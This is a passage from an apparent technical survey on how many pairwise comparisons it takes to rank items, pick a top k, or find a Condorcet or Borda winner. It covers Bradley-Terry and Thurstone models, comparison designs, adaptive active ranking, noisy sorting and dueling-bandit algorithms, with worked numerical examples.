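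Let G be the gap in Borda score between the items ranked k and k + 1. Counting wins succeeds if

G ≥ 8 × √(ln n / c),

with a failure probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. If the 8 is replaced by 1/7 and G is no larger than the result, every method fails with probability at least 1/7 for some preferences. This remains true if everyone knows that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, so knowing the model can reduce the number of votes by a constant factor at most.

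The constant factor could be large, however. The number of votes depends on the square of the constants 8 and 7, so its two bounds differ by a factor of (8 × 7)², or about 3,100. In the worked example, where G is about 0.05, the theorem guarantees success with 5.9 million votes and rules it out only below about 1,900.

The guarantee requires so many votes partly because its failure probability is extremely low, at 1/n¹⁴, or 1 in 10²⁸ for 100 items. Shah and Wainwright note that using a constant of 4 instead of 8 still keeps the failure probability below 1/n², or 1 in 10,000 for 100 items. This change reduces the number of votes needed to a quarter.

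In a balanced design under Bradley-Terry, the number of votes actually needed is much lower than either guarantee. Maximum likelihood chooses scores that make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair gets the same number of votes, an item with more wins must therefore have a higher estimated score. Counting wins then gives the same order as maximum likelihood, so the sharp condition of Chen and colleagues, which requires 132,000 votes in the example, also applies to counting wins.

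Counting wins and maximum likelihood can rank items differently when the design is unbalanced. An item may have more wins only because it appears more often or is compared with weaker items. Maximum likelihood corrects for this if the model is right.

Shah and Wainwright compared counting wins with Spectral MLE, a more complicated method designed for Bradley-Terry preferences, on 500 simulated items. Both methods found the top 125 correctly in every trial when preferences followed the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. Spectral MLE often failed when a single item broke the model by always beating the first quarter of the items and always losing to the others, or when the voters were a mixture of two groups with opposite preferences. Counting wins still succeeded in both cases, and was at least 100,000 times faster to compute.

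Counting wins is optimal for the hardest preferences with a given Borda gap, but it can take more votes than necessary in other cases. Suppose each item beats every lower-ranked item by the same margin m. Two neighbors then have the same win rate against everyone except each other, so their Borda scores differ by only 2m/n. Shah and Wainwright's result implies that counting wins recovers the full order with on the order of n³ (ln n)/m² votes. Taking the majority vote on each pair separately needs only on the order of n² (ln n)/m², because it ranks two neighbors using only the votes between them and ignores their comparisons with the other n − 2 items, which don't help tell them apart.

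### Accepting a few mistakes

Many people who want a top ten would accept eight or nine of the right items. Shah and Wainwright show that if up to h of the k chosen items may be wrong, the number of votes needed depends on the gap in Borda score between ranks k − h and k + h + 1. For a top ten with two mistakes allowed, this is the gap between 8th and 13th place. If the scores are evenly spaced, it is five times as wide as the gap between 10th and 11th, so the same guarantee takes one twenty-fifth as many votes.

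Chen and colleagues instead look at the share of mistakes. When k is a fixed proportion of n, this share falls roughly as

exp(−c × D² / (8V)),

and n doesn't appear. Suppose half the items have one score and the other half have a score 0.2 lower. About 1,080 comparisons per item are enough to put 95% of them in the correct half, whether there are 100 items or 10,000. Getting every item right takes about 3,130 comparisons per item for 100 items and 6,800 for 10,000.

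Picking a short list from a large field is harder, even when some mistakes are allowed. To get most of a top five right, c × D²/V has to exceed 2 ln n. This threshold rises with n because a larger field has more items outside the top five that could get into it by luck.

### Putting every item in order

A full ranking has to separate every pair of neighbors. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyze this under Bradley-Terry, for items whose scores are roughly evenly spaced. They measure the error by the number of inversions, meaning pairs that come out in the wrong order. If the gap between neighbors is g, the exact order requires approximately

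c × g² > 4V′ × ln n,

where V′ is calculated as V is, but from an item's actual opponents rather than the worst possible ones.

Suppose 100 items are evenly spaced over two units of score, about 350 Elo points. Neighbors are 0.02 apart, and V′ is about 4.4 for an item in the middle. Finding the exact order then takes roughly 200,000 comparisons per item, or 10 million in all. With the 132,000 votes from the earlier example, the standard error of a score is twice the gap between neighbors. Most items would land within a few places of their true rank, but the complete order would almost certainly contain mistakes.

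The best possible error rate starts to fall faster with additional votes at about this point. While the noise is larger than the gap between neighboring items, ranking is much like measuring a continuous quantity, and halving the number of inversions takes four times as many votes. Once the noise is smaller than the gap, the number of inversions falls exponentially with further votes. Removing the last few mistakes therefore takes fewer votes than the earlier ones would suggest, but only after enough votes have been collected to bring the noise below the gap.

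In a field several units wide, doubling every gap also reduces the number of votes required by only half. The signal becomes four times as strong, which alone would cut the votes by three quarters, but each item has half as many close opponents.

Chen and colleagues show why close opponents are useful with an example of four players whose scores are 201, 200, 199 and 0. If the first two never meet, their games against the third can show which is better, but their games against the fourth can't, because both win every time. A vote between items two units apart carries 42% as much information about their gap as a vote between equals, and at five units it carries less than 3%. Chen and colleagues' method uses some of the votes to sort the items into leagues of similar strength, then fits scores within neighboring leagues. Choosing close opponents before collecting most of the votes would save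 more votes, but it requires an adaptive design.

### Which pairs get the votes

An organizer can distribute the same number of votes across very different sets of pairs, and an electrical analogy helps compare them. In this analogy, each compared pair is a wire whose resistance is one divided by its number of votes. When the scores are close, the variance of the estimated gap between two items is about four times the effective resistance between them. Resistance adds up along a chain and falls when several parallel routes connect the items.

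The table applies this to 132,000 votes on 100 items, divided equally among the pairs in each design. It gives the standard error for the gap each design measures least precisely.

| Design | Standard error of the worst gap, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 10 |
| Star: every item against one baseline | 13 |
| Cycle: neighbors in a ring | 48 |
| Barbell: two fully compared groups of 50, joined by one pair | 49 |
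| Path: neighbors in a line | 95 |

The path would need about 99 times as many votes, or 13 million, to match the every-pair design, because its two end items are linked only through 98 others and the errors of all 99 comparisons between them add up. The barbell has many votes within each group but only 54 on the single pair that connects the two groups.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with n items and N comparisons, the sum of the squared errors over all items is of order n²/N for the every-pair and star designs. No design can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the path, cycle and barbell designs, the sum is at least of order n³/N in the worst case. In the paper's simulations, the every-pair and star designs had the lowest errors, and the path and barbell had the highest.

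Good accuracy doesn't require comparing all 4,950 pairs of 100 items. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a set of pairs in which each item has only a few opponents but every large group of items has many links to the rest. A star, in which every other item is compared only with a single baseline, is also easy to organize and makes sense if the baseline is about as good as the other items. If nearly every item beats the baseline, most of the votes do little to help rank the items.

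The resistance analogy has a rigorous basis. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama prove in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) that when each chosen pair gets many votes, the best achievable relative error scales with the square root of the design's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. Their follow-up, *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020), finds the best possible rate up to a constant and shows that a simple weighted least-squares method achieves it.

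Real datasets are often uneven, with some items meeting many more opponents than others. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues listed a general theory of maximum likelihood for such designs as an open problem. In October, three of them supplied much of it. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the gap between any two items by a constant times

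√(R × ln n) + (ln n)² / λ,

where R is the effective resistance between the two items and λ, the spectral gap, measures how well the votes connect the whole set. The bound holds if the spread of scores is bounded and λ grows faster than (ln n)². It places no limit on how unevenly the votes are distributed.

When the whole set is well connected, R is close to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two items' numbers of comparisons, so the accuracy depends mostly on the item with fewer comparisons. If one item has 100 comparisons and the other has 10,000, the standard error of their gap is about 35 Elo points, almost the same as if the second item had infinitely many.

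The second term matters when comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs. In Han and colleagues' example, two items are never compared with each other, but each is compared L times with every one of many others. Maximum likelihood exaggerates the gap between the two by about 3/(4L), and adding more opponents doesn't remove the bias. But with 100 comparisons per pair, the bias is only about one Elo point.

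### What changes under the Thurstone model

For closely matched items, choosing between Thurstone's Case V and Bradley-Terry makes very little difference. Shah and colleagues prove their bounds for a family of models that includes both, so the sum of squared errors is of order n²/N in either case, and only the constants differ. The order is also the same if voters pick the best of three or four items at a time or give numerical ratings. Whether ratings or votes are more efficient therefore depends on how noisy each judgement is, not on the number of items.

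For close pairs, V is π/2, or 1.57, under the Thurstone model when scores are measured in standard deviations of the difference between two perceptions, compared with 4 under Bradley-Terry. Gaps are also smaller on the Thurstone scale. A 55% win rate corresponds to a gap D of 0.126, compared with 0.201 under Bradley-Terry. V/D² is therefore about 99 in both models, so finding the top ten of 100 items still takes about 132,000 votes.

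The models differ more for lopsided pairs. When one item wins 95% of the time, a vote under Thurstone carries 35% as much information about the gap between the two items as a vote on an evenly matched pair, compared with 19% under Bradley-Terry.

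## How much does choosing each pair in light of earlier answers save?

An adaptive design moves votes from pairs whose order is already obvious to pairs that are still in doubt. This can cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 30 or more, or hardly at all, depending on how the scores are spaced and whether the goal is a top ten or a complete order.

### Sorting without errors

If every comparison gives the right answer, sorting 100 items takes at least log₂(100!) comparisons, or 525 when rounded up. This is because there are 100! possible orders, and even a well-chosen comparison rules out only about half of those that remain. For n items, the minimum approaches n log₂ n as n grows, and ordinary sorting methods come close to it. One such method inserts items one at a time, comparing each new item with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and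 so on.

A fixed design needs all 4,950 pairs. Any pair it leaves out might be neighbors in the true order, and no other comparison shows which of two neighbors comes first.

### When every answer is equally noisy

In the simplest noisy model, every pair has the same probability e that a vote contradicts the true order, and repeated votes on a pair are independent. The better item wins each vote with probability 1 − e, so the margin is ½ − e.

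An obvious approach is to run an ordinary sort and repeat each comparison until the answer is fairly certain. With 100 items, e = 0.3 and an overall failure probability of 5%, each comparison takes about 30 votes, or roughly 20,000 in all. This is wasteful because it makes every step of the sort almost certain, including early steps whose mistakes later votes would expose. Gu and Xu prove that the best possible number is approximately

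N ≈ [1/I(e) + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))] × n log₂ n,

where I(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the information in one vote, in bits. They give a method that achieves this constant and show that no method can have a smaller one if its failure probability is to vanish as n grows. Earlier work had only shown that the constant at e = 0.1 lies between 1.88 and 6.21. It is 2.28.

The 1/I(e) part reflects the votes needed to find each item's place. Specifying an order takes about n log₂ n bits, and each vote supplies at most I(e) bits.

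The other part is the comparisons needed to check neighbors. Even if we were given a finished list, we would have to confirm all n − 1 neighboring pairs, each with a failure probability below about 1/n. For each pair, we collect votes until one item has a large enough lead, which takes about log₂ n / ((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e)) votes.

The votes for placing items and the votes for checking neighbors add up, even though one vote might seem able to serve both purposes. To show this, Gu and Xu consider an easier problem in which the items form small groups of neighbors. Comparing two items from the same group reveals only that they belong together, and nobody has to sort the items within a group. This problem still takes nearly all of the placing votes, and they all go to pairs from different groups, so the votes for checking neighbors within groups are additional.

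Their method follows the same division. It sorts a small random sample of the items, uses a noisy version of binary search to place each remaining item in a gap between two sampled ones, and then carefully sorts the items within each gap. Inserting items one by one into their final places would take more comparisons, because each new item has to be checked against the neighbors above and below it, which doubles the second part of the constant.

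For 100 items, the formula gives:

| Error rate e | Bits per vote | Votes for placing | Votes for checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 664 | 0 | 664 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1,250 | 260 | 1,510 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 5,600 | 1,360 | 6,960 |
| 0.4 | 0.029 | 22,870 | 5,680 | 28,550 |

These figures include only the leading terms, and the omitted terms matter with 100 items. In the error-free row, for example, the true minimum is 525 comparisons, not 664. For error rates near one half, the total is about 0.43 × n log₂ n / m², so sorting scales as 1/m², just as a single pair does.

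A fixed design needs far more votes in this model. As in the earlier example with equal margins, only the votes between two neighbors can separate them, and the designer doesn't know beforehand which pairs are neighbors. At e = 0.3, getting all 99 neighboring pairs right with 95% confidence takes about 63 votes on each of the 4,950 pairs, or 310,000 in all. The adaptive method takes about 7,000. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of votes needed grows as n² log n for fixed designs and n log n for adaptive ones.

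Extra reliability takes relatively few additional comparisons. According to Zhu and colleagues, the failure probability f affects the average number of comparisons an adaptive method needs only through the part used for checking, where it appears as log(n/f). For 100 items, cutting f from 5% to 0.1% increases that part by about 50%.

### When each pair gets only one answer

All of these results assume that repeating a question gets a new, independent answer. If it always gets the same answer, for example because the only judge remembers their earlier choice, exact sorting becomes impossible.

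Votes against the other 98 items can't show which of the items ranked 40th and 41st should be higher, so the only useful evidence is the single vote between them. If that vote is wrong, the mistake can't be detected from the other votes.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, prove that if each comparison has probability e of giving the wrong answer, any method will reverse two given items that are adjacent in the true order with probability at least ½ × e/(1 − e). At e = 0.3 this is 21%. A list of 100 items contains 50 non-overlapping adjacent pairs, so on average at least 10.7 of them will be reversed, even if all 4,950 possible pairs are compared.

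Geissmann and colleagues' algorithm can still find an approximate ranking with only on the order of n log n comparisons if e is below ¼. With high probability, it puts every item within order log n places of its true rank, and the total displacement is of order n. They also show that no method can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor.

### Why close neighbors dominate the cost

The equal-noise model assumes that the best item beats the second-best as reliably as it beats the worst. In real data, items of similar quality beat each other about half the time, and a complete ranking requires putting those pairs in the right order.

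In the earlier example, 100 items have Bradley-Terry scores evenly spaced over two units. The top item beats the bottom one 88% of the time, so about five votes are enough to order them with an error probability of 0.05%. The better of two neighbors wins only 50.5% of the time, and ordering them equally reliably takes about 37,000 votes, even if we know that percentage in advance and stop as early as possible. Confirming all 99 neighboring pairs this way takes about 3.7 million votes. Finding each item's approximate position takes very few votes in comparison.

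Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, analyze margins that are unequal and unknown. Under strong stochastic transitivity, their method finds the exact order with a number of comparisons of order

sum over all items of [ln(n/f) + ln ln(1/mᵢ)] / mᵢ²,

where mᵢ is item i's margin against its closest neighbor. Under mild conditions, no method that works for all such preferences can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The same lower bound holds for methods that know the preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

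One method guesses a margin and tries to insert an item by noisy binary search. If the guess is too large, the attempt usually either puts the item in the right place or returns "unsure", in which case the method tries again with a smaller guess. Easy items therefore need few votes, and only the difficult ones need many.

Suppose 90 items have a margin of 0.1 against their closest neighbor and ten have a margin of 0.01. Ignoring logarithms, the 90 items contribute 9,000 to the sum and the ten contribute 100,000. If every item contributed as much as one with the smallest margin, the total would be 1 million instead of 109,000.

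### Retiring items as soon as their place is clear

A top ten doesn't require a complete order, so most close neighbors no longer matter. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Do Not Help*, the journal version of their 2016 paper, analyze a simple algorithm for this kind of goal. To find the top ten of 100 items by Borda score, it works as follows:

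1. Compare each item that doesn't yet have a place with an opponent drawn at random from the other 99, and update the item's share of wins.
2. Calculate an anytime-valid safety distance, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.
3. If an item's share exceeds that of the current 11th item by more than the safety distance, put it in the top ten for good. If it falls short of the current 10th item's share by more than that distance, rule it out for good.
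4. Stop collecting votes for items that now have a place, though they can still serve as opponents. Repeat until every item has one.

Let Bᵢ be the Borda score of the item ranked i. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to find the top k is

sum over the top k of 1/(Bᵢ − Bₖ₊₁)² + sum over the rest of 1/(Bₖ − Bᵢ)².

When pairs are chosen adaptively, the number of comparisons each item needs depends on its own distance from the boundary. For a fixed design, Shah and Wainwright give the corresponding number as n ln n/(Bₖ − Bₖ₊₁)², so every item must be compared as often as the smallest gap requires.

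Suppose the Borda scores of 100 items are evenly spaced from 0.25 to 0.75. The table shows 1/gap² for several items when k is 10. The entries show only the relative number of votes each item needs.

| Rank | Gap to the far side of the boundary | Adaptive cost per item | Fixed cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 11 | 0.005 | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| 9 or 12 | 0.010 | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| 5 or 16 | 0.030 | 1,090 | 39,200 |
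| 1 or 20 | 0.051 | 392 | 39,200 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5 | 39,200 |
| All 100 items | | 125,000 | 3.9 million |

The fixed total is about 31 times the adaptive total, and the two items at the boundary account for 63% of the adaptive total. Heckel and colleagues get a similar ratio, about 30, from the estimated scores in PlaNYC, an online survey that asked people to choose between environmental proposals for New York City. With more items in the same range of scores, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of items, n, because the adaptive total grows as n² and the fixed total as n³.

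Allowing some mistakes reduces the adaptive total further. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* modifies the algorithm so that it doesn't have to separate the items closest to the boundary. If up to two of the chosen ten may be wrong, the paper's formula gives a total about six times smaller for the evenly spaced scores above. With more items and more allowed mistakes, the reduction is roughly proportional to the number of mistakes allowed.

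Random opponents are convenient but not always the best choice. In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) choose both items in each comparison, assuming Bradley-Terry or a similar model. They treat the problem as a game in which a designer distributes the votes and an adversary picks the pair whose order those votes leave most vulnerable to being reversed. The adversary must pick one item inside the top k and one outside it, which gives 900 possible pairs for a top ten of 100. Their algorithm learns the best distribution as votes arrive. In the limit as the failure probability goes to zero, its average number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum, including the constant, but this doesn't guarantee that it reaches that minimum at a failure probability of 5%.

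### Does it help to know the model?

Heckel and colleagues' algorithm assumes nothing about the win probabilities. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are far more restrictive, so an algorithm that assumes one of them might need many fewer votes.

Heckel and colleagues show that it can save at most a logarithmic factor when no comparison is close to certain. Even an algorithm that knows the exact curve linking scores to win probabilities needs, on average, at least

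C × ln(1/(2f)) × (the same sum of 1/gap²).

If all win probabilities lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, C is 0.164 for Bradley-Terry and 0.169 for Thurstone. If they lie between 25% and 75%, C is 0.07 for Bradley-Terry and 0.079 for Thurstone. Restricting attention to these models doesn't exclude the hard cases, because for any Borda scores that some set of preferences can produce, there are Bradley-Terry preferences with the same scores and hence the same sum.

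This result describes how the number of votes grows, so assuming a model could still reduce the number of votes needed by a large constant factor. The proof for the active ranking algorithm has a constant of 2,003, which Heckel and colleagues didn't try to optimize, so the upper and lower bounds are thousands of times apart. Their simulations are more informative. When the goal was to find the best of ten items, active ranking used fewer votes than two algorithms that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win probabilities were very close to one. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the Bradley-Terry win probabilities with random numbers, active ranking remained reliable, while the other two often failed.

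The exception for nearly certain comparisons comes from the range of the scores. If no item beats another more than 75% of the time, all 100 Bradley-Terry scores must fit within 1.1 units. Neighbors are then at most 0.011 apart on average, and any method needs many comparisons to separate them. If the scores can spread over hundreds of units, the better item nearly always wins, so one comparison with the middle item rules out half the list, and sorting takes fewer than 700 comparisons. Active ranking would still compare items with random opponents, and because neighboring Borda scores differ by only 1/99, its sum of 1/gap² for the complete order is about 980,000.

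In simulations, Ren and colleagues' insertion method needed far fewer comparisons than active ranking to find complete orders, including on Bradley-Terry data where each item was about 1.5 times as strong as the next. With such strengths, the outcomes of comparisons between distant items are almost certain, so the result is consistent with Heckel and colleagues' theorem.

### When adaptivity saves little

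Active ranking has no advantage if every item is equally close to the boundary. For example, if the top ten of 100 items share one score and the other ninety share a lower one, every item needs the same precision, so active ranking takes as many comparisons as a fixed design, up to logarithmic factors.

A complete order has a similar problem, because every item is next to a boundary. For the 100 Bradley-Terry items spaced evenly over two units, a fixed design takes about 10 million votes, while checking neighbors adaptively takes 3.7 million, a little over a third as many. Most of the saving comes from stopping early on pairs with lopsided results. The calculation assumes that the margin and a provisional order are already known.

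Adaptivity also does little when the budget is small. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared active ranking with simply counting wins on two datasets, using between 8 and 256 comparisons, and found almost no difference in accuracy. It describes active ranking as too conservative, with many pairs left unresolved. This is unsurprising given the formula for the safety distance. With 100 items, a failure probability of 5% and 256 comparisons per item, an item's share of wins has to clear the boundary by about 0.6 before the algorithm retires it. Hardly any real item does, so the algorithm keeps giving every item the same number of votes, as a fixed design would. For a gap of 0.05, the standard setting requires about 40,000 comparisons per item. Heckel and colleagues note that a smaller safety distance works better in practice, but the proof no longer covers it.

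Adaptivity also doesn't help much if the organizer can't tell which comparisons are informative, as Lee found when redistributing votes among prompts. It takes longer, because each round has to wait for the previous round's answers, whereas a fixed design can send every pair to voters at once. Choosing pairs in large batches recovers some of that time, but the organizer can't use answers from a batch to choose other pairs in it.

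## How many comparisons does it take to find the single best item?

Finding the best of n items usually takes far fewer comparisons than ranking them all, because the order of the other items doesn't matter. If the best item beats every rival by a clear margin, the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to n. A single close rival can make that number several times larger, although comparing each of the two with other items can sometimes show which is better in fewer comparisons.

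Most of the theory comes from research on dueling bandits. In the older bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a gambler plays one machine at a time and sees how much it pays. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. Most of this research defines the best item as the Condorcet winner, the one that beats each of the others more often than not.

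### Losing little or naming the winner

Some researchers want an algorithm that identifies the best item with failure probability f and then stops, while others want one that keeps regret low as it serves live users. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) defines the regret of one comparison as the average of the best item's margins over the two items shown. If those margins are 0.1 and 0.3, the regret is 0.2. The regret is zero only when the best item is compared with itself.

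Their algorithm, RUCB, repeats four steps:

1. For each pair, take the share of wins so far and add a bonus of √(α ln t / votes on that pair), where t is the round number and α is a constant above one half. This gives an optimistic win rate.
2. Pick a champion whose optimistic win rate against every other item is at least one half. If there isn't one, pick any item at random.
3. Pick the challenger with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion. The champion's rate against itself counts as exactly one half, so it meets itself only when no rival still looks able to beat it.
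4. Compare the two and update the tally.

The bonus for a pair keeps growing while the pair goes uncompared, so RUCB keeps checking rivals, but less and less often. Its total regret grows in proportion to ln t. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), earlier work had proved that regret over T rounds must be at least of order n ln T.

A simple strategy shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the learner collects votes until its chance of having the wrong winner is f, then compares its chosen item with itself for the rest of the T rounds. A wrong choice adds regret proportional to T, so f should be about 1/T, and ln(1/f) becomes ln T. For a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, while for f = 5%, ln(1/f) is 3.0. Keeping regret low therefore takes several times as much evidence as naming a winner with 95% confidence. Most of the million rounds produce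 no information, because they compare an item with itself.

Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, also consider a milder penalty, weak regret, under which a round is free if at least one of the two items is the winner. The learner can then keep its likely winner in every comparison and go on testing challengers against it at no cost. They obtain these budgets, where m is the smallest margin between any two items:

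| Aim | Budget, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Name the winner | (n/m²) × (ln(1/f) + ln(1/m)) comparisons |
| Keep weak regret low | (n/m²) × ln(1/m) costly rounds, however long it runs |
| Keep ordinary ("strong") regret low for T rounds | (n/m²) × (ln T + ln(1/m)) costly rounds |

A knockout tournament is a classical way to find the best item. In *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017) describe an algorithm called Knockout, which pairs the items at random and compares each pair until one item is clearly ahead or the pair reaches a cap on votes. The winners go on to the next round. Each round has half as many pairs as the one before, so later rounds can use more votes per pair. Knockout uses the extra votes to hold each successive round to smaller errors and smaller risks, which keeps the totals within preset limits.

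Knockout guarantees a near-best item, one that loses to the best by at most a tolerance τ. It takes on the order of (n/τ²) × ln(1/f) comparisons, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. But the constant is large. For 16 items, τ = 0.1 and f = 5%, the expression gives about 4,800 comparisons, while the published algorithm's caps on comparisons per pair add up to about 144,000. The algorithm stops well before the cap for pairs in which one item is clearly better.

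### The standard budget for a Condorcet winner

If mᵢ is the winner's margin over rival i, the standard budget for naming the Condorcet winner is

N ≈ ln(1/f) × (sum over all rivals of 1/mᵢ²).

Each term is the usual cost of settling one pair, so the formula amounts to checking the winner against each rival in turn.

Suppose there are 20 items and the winner beats each of the other 19 by 0.1, or 60% of the time. Each rival contributes 1/0.1² = 100, and the sum is 1,900. For f = 5%, multiplying by 3.0 gives about 5,700 comparisons. If the winner instead beats one rival by only 0.01, or 51% of the time, that rival contributes 10,000 and the other 18 contribute 1,800. The total rises to about 35,000 comparisons, and that one rival accounts for 85% of them.

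These figures ignore constants. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, prove an exact minimum for the average number of comparisons, which comes to about 1,500 in the first case and 9,500 in the second. This assumes that no rival loses to a third item by more than it loses to the winner.

In a knockout tournament, the best item is eliminated only if one of its own matches gives the wrong result, so neither mistakes in other matches nor circular preferences among the other items affect the outcome. Wang and Ding use this to avoid assuming transitivity. Their method starts with an arbitrary champion and matches it against one other item, then the winner of a tournament among two more, then the winner of a tournament among four more, and so on. Larger tournaments get a larger share of the allowed failure probability, which keeps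 the total number of comparisons proportional to n.

However, Wang and Ding calculate their guarantee as if every pair were as close as the closest one. If just one pair among the 20 items has a margin of 0.01, their expression gives about 1.5 million comparisons, although tests on the clear pairs would again stop early. When all the margins are equal, the number their expression gives is within a factor of about ln(1/m) of the worst-case minimum.

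### Ruling out a close rival through third items

To identify the Condorcet winner, it is enough to show that every other item loses to something, even if the votes haven't shown that the winner beats its closest rival. If that rival, R, loses to the winner by 0.01 but to another item, X, by 0.3, a few dozen votes between R and X can rule R out.

The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand which opponent is X. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out what the search costs. For each item i other than the winner, choose a number sᵢ, and let Lᵢ be the size of that item's sᵢ-th largest loss. At least sᵢ opponents then beat item i by Lᵢ or more. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the budget has two parts:

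exploration = (largest value over i of n ln(1/f) / (sᵢLᵢ²)) + (sum over i of n / (sᵢLᵢ²))

certification = sum over i of ln(1/f) / Lᵢ².

Exploration votes are used to find an opponent that clearly beats item i. About one in every n/sᵢ opponents does, and recognizing one takes about 1/Lᵢ² votes. Certification votes confirm those losses to the required confidence. A smaller sᵢ means a bigger loss, which takes fewer votes to certify but may be harder to find. The total number of votes is the smaller of the standard total and the sum of exploration and certification votes at the best choice of sᵢ. The algorithm doesn't need to know the best choice in advance.

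In the example of 20 items with one near tie, suppose the 19 rivals are arranged in a circle so that each loses to nine of the others by 0.3. Setting every sᵢ to 9 then gives about 540 comparisons for exploration and 630 for certification, or 1,200 in total. The standard formula gives 35,000. If each rival has only one such loss, exploration rises to about 4,900 and the total to 5,500. These figures leave out large logarithmic factors, one of them a sixth power, so a working method would need many more comparisons.

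The algorithm scores each remaining candidate partly on its result against the strongest opponent the algorithm can find and partly on its results against the others. It drops the lowest-scoring eighth, repeats this until one candidate is left, and starts again with twice the budget if the evidence is too weak. Saad and colleagues simulated 64 items in which about 30% of the comparisons among the losers had clear margins, after tuning each method's constants once. Their method used fewer comparisons than MidSearch, a 2024 algorithm that achieves the standard budget. An older method that finds a likely winner and then verifies it was sometimes competitive at 64 items, but the number of comparisons it needed grew much faster between 100 and 900 items.

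The lower bounds show that both parts are necessary. Any reliable method needs, on average, at least a quarter of

ln(1/(4f)) × (sum over i of 1/(item i's largest loss)²),

which corresponds to certification with every sᵢ equal to 1. For exploration, Saad and colleagues take any set of preferences without ties and rearrange which opponents inflict each item's losses. They prove that for some rearrangement, with probability at least f, the method needs as many comparisons as the exploration formula gives, up to logarithmic factors.

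That second bound concerns unlucky runs, and the average number of comparisons can be much lower. As f approaches zero with n fixed, the find-and-verify method's average depends on f only through the number of comparisons needed to certify each item's largest loss. But the number of comparisons that a method exceeds with probability f can be up to n times larger, and someone with a fixed budget has to plan for this larger number.

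The standard formula remains optimal when every item does worst against the winner. This holds under strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy. In those models, an item that nearly ties with the winner also does nearly as well as the winner against every other item, so no third item clearly beats it. The near tie then does raise the number of comparisons needed from about 5,700 to 35,000.

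### Accepting a near-best item

If the two best items tie exactly, a method that must find the exact winner may never stop. Accepting any item within τ of the best solves this problem. Each rival then needs at most about ln(1/f)/τ² votes, however close it is to the winner.

In the near-tied example, a tolerance of 0.05 makes either of the top two items acceptable. The close rival's contribution falls from 10,000 to 400. If the clear rivals still contribute 100 each, the total is about 6,600 comparisons instead of 35,000. Knockout's general bound, which counts 1/τ² for every item, gives about 24,000. A tolerance of 0.01 would not reduce the total, because it is no larger than the margin between the top two items.

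These savings require some order in the preferences. Knockout assumes strong stochastic transitivity and also that A's margin over C is at most the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. Without the second condition, small losses of quality in successive rounds could add up to a big one.

*The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) finds that under weak stochastic transitivity alone, selecting a near-best item can take on the order of n² comparisons. An item may clearly lose to only one other and nearly tie with the rest, so a method may have to try most of the pairs to find that loss. A slightly stronger condition reduces the number to order n. It requires that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A beats C at least as often as the less frequent of those two wins.

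### When no item beats all the others

If there is no Condorcet winner, one alternative is to look for the Borda winner, the item most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent. Comparing an item with a random opponent is like pulling the arm of a slot machine whose average payout is the item's Borda score, so any algorithm for the older bandit problem can find the Borda winner. As with active ranking, this takes roughly ln(1/f) times the sum of 1/gap² comparisons, where each gap is now the winner's lead in Borda score over another item.

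The Borda winner can be much easier or much harder to find than the Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, one item beats every other item 51% of the time and another nearly always wins its other comparisons. If there are 20 items and the remaining 18 are evenly matched, finding the Borda winner takes about 230 comparisons by this formula, while the standard budget for the Condorcet winner is 570,000. The Borda winner is harder to find if the 20 items have a strict order and each beats every lower one 60% of the time. The same item is then best by both definitions, but neighboring Borda scores differ by only about 0.01, so the Borda formula gives about 43,000 comparisons, compared with 5,700 for the Condorcet winner.

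*Sparse Dueling Bandits* describes a way to use fewer comparisons. In two web-search datasets, a small set of well-chosen opponents was enough to show that the best item had a higher Borda score than its rivals. An algorithm that looks for such opponents can drop rivals sooner than one that averages over all opponents. Without some assumption like this, that a few opponents are enough to separate the items, the lower bound for active ranking still applies.

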